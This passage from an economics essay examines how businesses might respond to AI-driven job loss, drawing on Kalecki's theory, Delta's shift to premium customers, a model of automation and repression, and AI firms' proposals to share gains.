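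Business leaders also disliked public investment because it could spread from schools and roads to railways and power companies. Subsidies for household spending, such as family allowances, carry no such risk, yet Kalecki wrote that business experts opposed them even more strongly, on the principle that people should earn their bread. The economics blog heteconomist suggests that companies objected because subsidies make people less dependent on wages, since a principle probably wouldn't stop them from making money.

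Kalecki's last reason was that full employment would weaken discipline. If everybody could easily find another job, workers would have little reason to fear dismissal, they would strike more often and managers would lose authority. He argued that business leaders valued "discipline in the factories" more than profits, but he gave no evidence from individual companies. The two motives are also hard to separate, because undisciplined staff reduce profits. The US Chamber's campaign against extra unemployment benefits in 2021 could fit either motive.

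Kalecki was better at predicting what businesses would accept. He expected them to agree to government help in a slump but resist it afterwards, and to prefer lower interest rates, income tax cuts and investment subsidies, which leave the decision to invest with companies. American companies did campaign for the 1964 tax cut. They also accepted one-off stimulus cheques in 2020 more readily than continuing benefits in 2021. A basic income for people displaced by AI would be permanent, so by his argument it is the kind of programme companies would resist most.

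### What AI does to Kalecki's argument

Kalecki did not consider an economy that needs few workers, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. Companies should care less about disciplining workers as they cut staff. Suppose a basic income adds $30 million a year to a store chain's profit through extra sales, but the chain has to pay each employee $1,000 more a year to keep them. Its annual profit would fall by $70 million if it had 100,000 employees, but rise by $20 million if it had 10,000.

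Firms would probably still fear the state, and their fear might grow. If most households lived on public payments, politicians would decide each year how much money shoppers had, and voters would have a direct interest in raising taxes on automated companies. Those companies could no longer threaten mass layoffs, but they could still threaten to move their machines, and the tax revenue they generate, abroad.

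Such companies might therefore prefer the investment subsidies that Kalecki expected, but these could make displacement worse. In the seven-firm layoff model, a subsidy covering a fifth of the cost of AI would raise the share of tasks that each firm automates from 65% to 71%. Kalecki objected instead that each new slump would require a further cut in interest rates or taxes, until interest rates had to be negative and the income tax a subsidy.

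### Finding richer customers

A company can also replace the customers it is losing. According to Lake (2026), *Delta's CEO spent 15 years turning the airline into a premium brand*, Delta Air Lines has spent fifteen years persuading passengers to pay more for a better flight. In the first quarter of 2026, its premium tickets brought in $5.4 billion, only $41 million less than ordinary main cabin tickets. Premium revenue grew 14% in a year, while main cabin revenue grew 1%. Nearly half the seats on Delta's new long-haul planes are premium, compared with 30% on the planes they replace. Chief executive Ed Bastian told investors that richer customers were becoming "more immune" to the headlines.

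Delta started this long before companies could replace office staff with AI, so it was not a response to displacement. Its ordinary passengers had not disappeared either. Delta reported that main cabin revenue per seat-mile grew by more than 10% in the second quarter. Premium cabins also rely on business travel. Delta (2026) reported record sales to corporate customers, led by banking, aerospace and defence, and technology. If AI replaced many of the analysts and engineers who fly for these companies, Delta would lose premium passengers too.

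Moving upmarket can still be more profitable than lobbying because a company keeps the whole benefit. Suppose a hotel chain has lost $100 million a year in profit because its guests have become poorer. Refitting its hotels for richer guests would cost $30 million a year and bring back $50 million, a net gain of $20 million. A national transfer would bring back $80 million, and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. The campaign is worth more than the refit only if it raises the transfer's chances by more than 31 percentage points (($20 million + $5 million) / $80 million), which few companies could do alone.

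The chain could refit and also campaign for redistribution, but the refit would weaken its reason to campaign. Once its guests are rich, a transfer to poorer households brings it less money, and those guests may have to pay the tax that funds it.

Moving upmarket doesn't work if every company tries it. Suppose ten carmakers each sell 200,000 expensive cars a year and 800,000 ordinary ones. If they all gave up ordinary cars and doubled their output of expensive ones, they would have four million to sell to people who now buy two million. Moving upmarket is even harder for grocers, because rich households spend only a little over twice as much on groceries as poor ones. A grocer needs to win nearly one rich household from its rivals for every two poor ones it loses.

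Unlike a shop or a landlord, a carmaker can export, so it could benefit from redistribution abroad without paying for it. If Germany gave displaced workers a generous income and the United States did not, an American carmaker could sell to Germans while US taxes stayed low. This works only if some other country keeps its people's incomes up.

Some companies could sell to governments or other businesses. A carmaker could build army trucks. Delta already repairs engines for other airlines, and its maintenance revenue grew by 32% in the second quarter. But other airlines need passengers, and governments need tax revenue, so these markets would also shrink if wages fell far enough. Companies that can't find richer, foreign or government customers have the strongest reason to lobby for transfers.

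### Force instead of transfers

Owners could also support a government that keeps order by force. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts only for the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. In the model, automation moves income from workers to owners, workers may revolt, and owners lose everything if a revolt succeeds.

Each worker decides whether to join a revolt that succeeds only if enough others join. Low wages mean that workers have less to lose, and high incomes for owners mean that they have more to gain. In the simplest version, the chance that the state survives is

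total wages / (β × owners' income)

where β measures how strongly the prospect of success tempts workers to revolt. Suppose β is 2, wages are 60 and owners' income is 40. The state has a 75% chance of surviving, so the owners can expect an income of 30. If more automation raises owners' income to 55 and cuts wages to 50, the chance falls to 45%, and the owners can expect only 25.

The owners' expected income always equals total wages divided by β, so a state that cared only about owners and could only regulate automation would choose the level of automation that maximized total wages. Such regulation resembles the ban on AI that some producers wanted in Saint-Paul's model, but the motive is fear of revolt rather than a wish to keep customers. Firms would not limit automation on their own, because each ignores how much its own automation adds to the risk of revolt, just as each ignores its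 rivals' lost sales in the layoff trap.

The state can also tax income to fund public services that people would lose if they revolted, or it can pay for repression. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. β is 4, workers value public services at three times their cost, and repression costs 20% of output and leaves a 5% chance that a revolt succeeds.

| Wages as a share of output | Tax rate if the state redistributes | Chance that the state then survives | Owners' expected share of output with redistribution | Owners' expected share of output with repression |
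|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 94% | 23% | 19% |
| 40% | 42% | 63% | 22% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% | 38% | 19% | 76% |

Owners do better with redistribution when workers still earn 60% of output. As wages disappear, the state has to tax more to redistribute and is still less likely to survive, while the cost of repression stays at 20%. Automation therefore makes repression more attractive.

The table takes the wage share as given, but in the model the state also decides how much to automate. A state that redistributes holds automation below the level firms would choose in a free market, while one that represses pushes it above that level because owners gain when less of the economy's income goes to workers. An economy can start with redistribution and switch to repression once it has built up enough machines.

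In the model, a stronger threat of revolt makes owners less generous. Public services can contain a weak threat at low cost, but they are unreliable against a strong one. Suppose repression cost 60% of output, so that it gave owners 38% in the last row. With β at 4, redistribution would give them only 19%, so they would choose repression. With β at 1.8, redistribution would give them 42%, so they would choose redistribution.

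Acemoglu and colleagues extend the argument to democracies, where workers would vote for the highest tax the state could collect. If a coup cost as much as repression does in the table, owners in a fully automated economy would prefer a coup to any tax above 24%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the cost of repression is fixed. If keeping order cost more as more people lost their jobs, redistribution would look better. But AI could also make surveillance cheaper, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, which would favour repression. The results also rest on the strong assumption that the state serves only owners, who all have the same interests.

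The model's most important omission for consumer industries is demand. Owners in the model lose no sales when workers become poor, because everything the economy produces finds a buyer. In reality, a grocer would lose customers if workers became poor, even if police prevented unrest, while a company that sold machines to other machine owners would not. Repression should therefore appeal less to consumer-facing firms than to the owners in the model, though this is an inference.

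The model also leaves out lobbying, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics. In the historical cases they mention, Mexico's government repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Brazil combined some repression with redistribution when landless people protested in the 1990s.

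Some rich people have argued publicly for paying. The venture capitalist Nick Hanauer warned in 2014 that he saw "pitchforks" in the future. He was also among 100 millionaires who signed an open letter for the 2025 Davos summit that presented the choice as taxes or pitchforks. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of companies.

### Waiting for somebody else

A company can also do nothing and hope that others will win the transfers. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *Capitalists Implicitly Expect Us to Save Them From Themselves*, accuses investors and AI executives of relying on this. He points to Citadel Securities, which said in its reply to the Citrini scenario that it would expect democracies facing mass displacement to change fiscal policy to prevent the worst outcomes. Ken Griffin, who owns the firm, is one of the largest Republican donors, and Nolan argues that political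 money from people like him makes such policies less likely.

The two positions contradict each other less directly than Nolan suggests, because a firm's analysts can predict a tax that its owner would vote against. But Nolan is right that the prediction is less reassuring when the people who benefit most from automation are paying to prevent the tax.

Waiting can be sensible for a single company. The supermarket chain that stood to earn $450 million from a transfer would add at most $22.5 million to its expected earnings by campaigning for a bill that already had a 95% chance of passing. If the bill's chances were even and a $10 million campaign could raise them by ten points, the campaign would add $45 million. The risk is that every company waits while the outcome is still in doubt. Consumer industries did little to push for stimulus cheques in 2020, which Congress passed anyway, or for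 Nixon's income plan, which failed.

### Are early offers credible?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals to share the gains from AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that such offers cannot settle anything yet. It compares them to a settlement offer from one side in a negotiation that has not begun. No organised group of displaced workers exists to accept the terms or to enforce them if a company backs out.

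The essay also argues that the companies are offering too little. If AI displaced many workers, voters would probably demand much heavier taxes, bans on AI in some industries and a right for workers to veto automation. The essay's guess is that a real backlash would begin once unemployment had risen by two percentage points and the public blamed AI. It describes this threshold as arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment.

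In May, Free Systems found no bill that took populist-style action against mass displacement. By the autumn, members of Congress had introduced the token tax, and Bernie Sanders wanted his far heavier one-time tax. Demands had started to exceed the companies' proposals before mass layoffs began. This supports the essay's argument about escalation but suggests that the essay underestimated how soon escalation would start.

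A company could make its offer more credible by binding itself in advance. Free Systems suggests agreements that would make AI companies share profits and compensate displaced workers, but only if measured job losses reached a set level. If a company thought there was a 10% chance of owing $1 billion, its expected cost would be $100 million. That is low enough for the company to agree to, and it would still have to pay the full amount if job losses reached the set level. Anthropic's framework is tied to unemployment but contains no such commitment.

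The choice of trigger could determine whether companies ever have to pay. Free Systems cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. But they expected many more people to be neither working nor looking for work, and the official unemployment rate doesn't count them. Under that forecast, a payment that began at 10% unemployment would never start, even if millions had lost their livelihoods. An agreement based on the share of adults in work would be harder to escape, although companies could still dispute how much of a fall was due to AI.

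Fear has led employers to accept worse terms than they first offered. Some American employers accepted social insurance in the 1930s because they expected something more costly. Free Systems itself notes that Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from populists such as Huey Long. Kalecki observed in 1943 that business leaders could no longer oppose all government action in a slump, partly because the public was determined not to return to mass unemployment.

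Early proposals could also influence what governments do once that pressure exists. Free Systems argues that politicians in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are already available. If so, a wealth fund or token tax that an AI company has already described in detail could become law even if nobody trusts the company.

But AI could weaken some of the pressure that influenced employers in the past. A company that has replaced its workers has little to fear from a strike, because it doesn't need them back. Displaced workers could still vote, so in a democracy the threat of a harsher law should outlast the threat of a strike.
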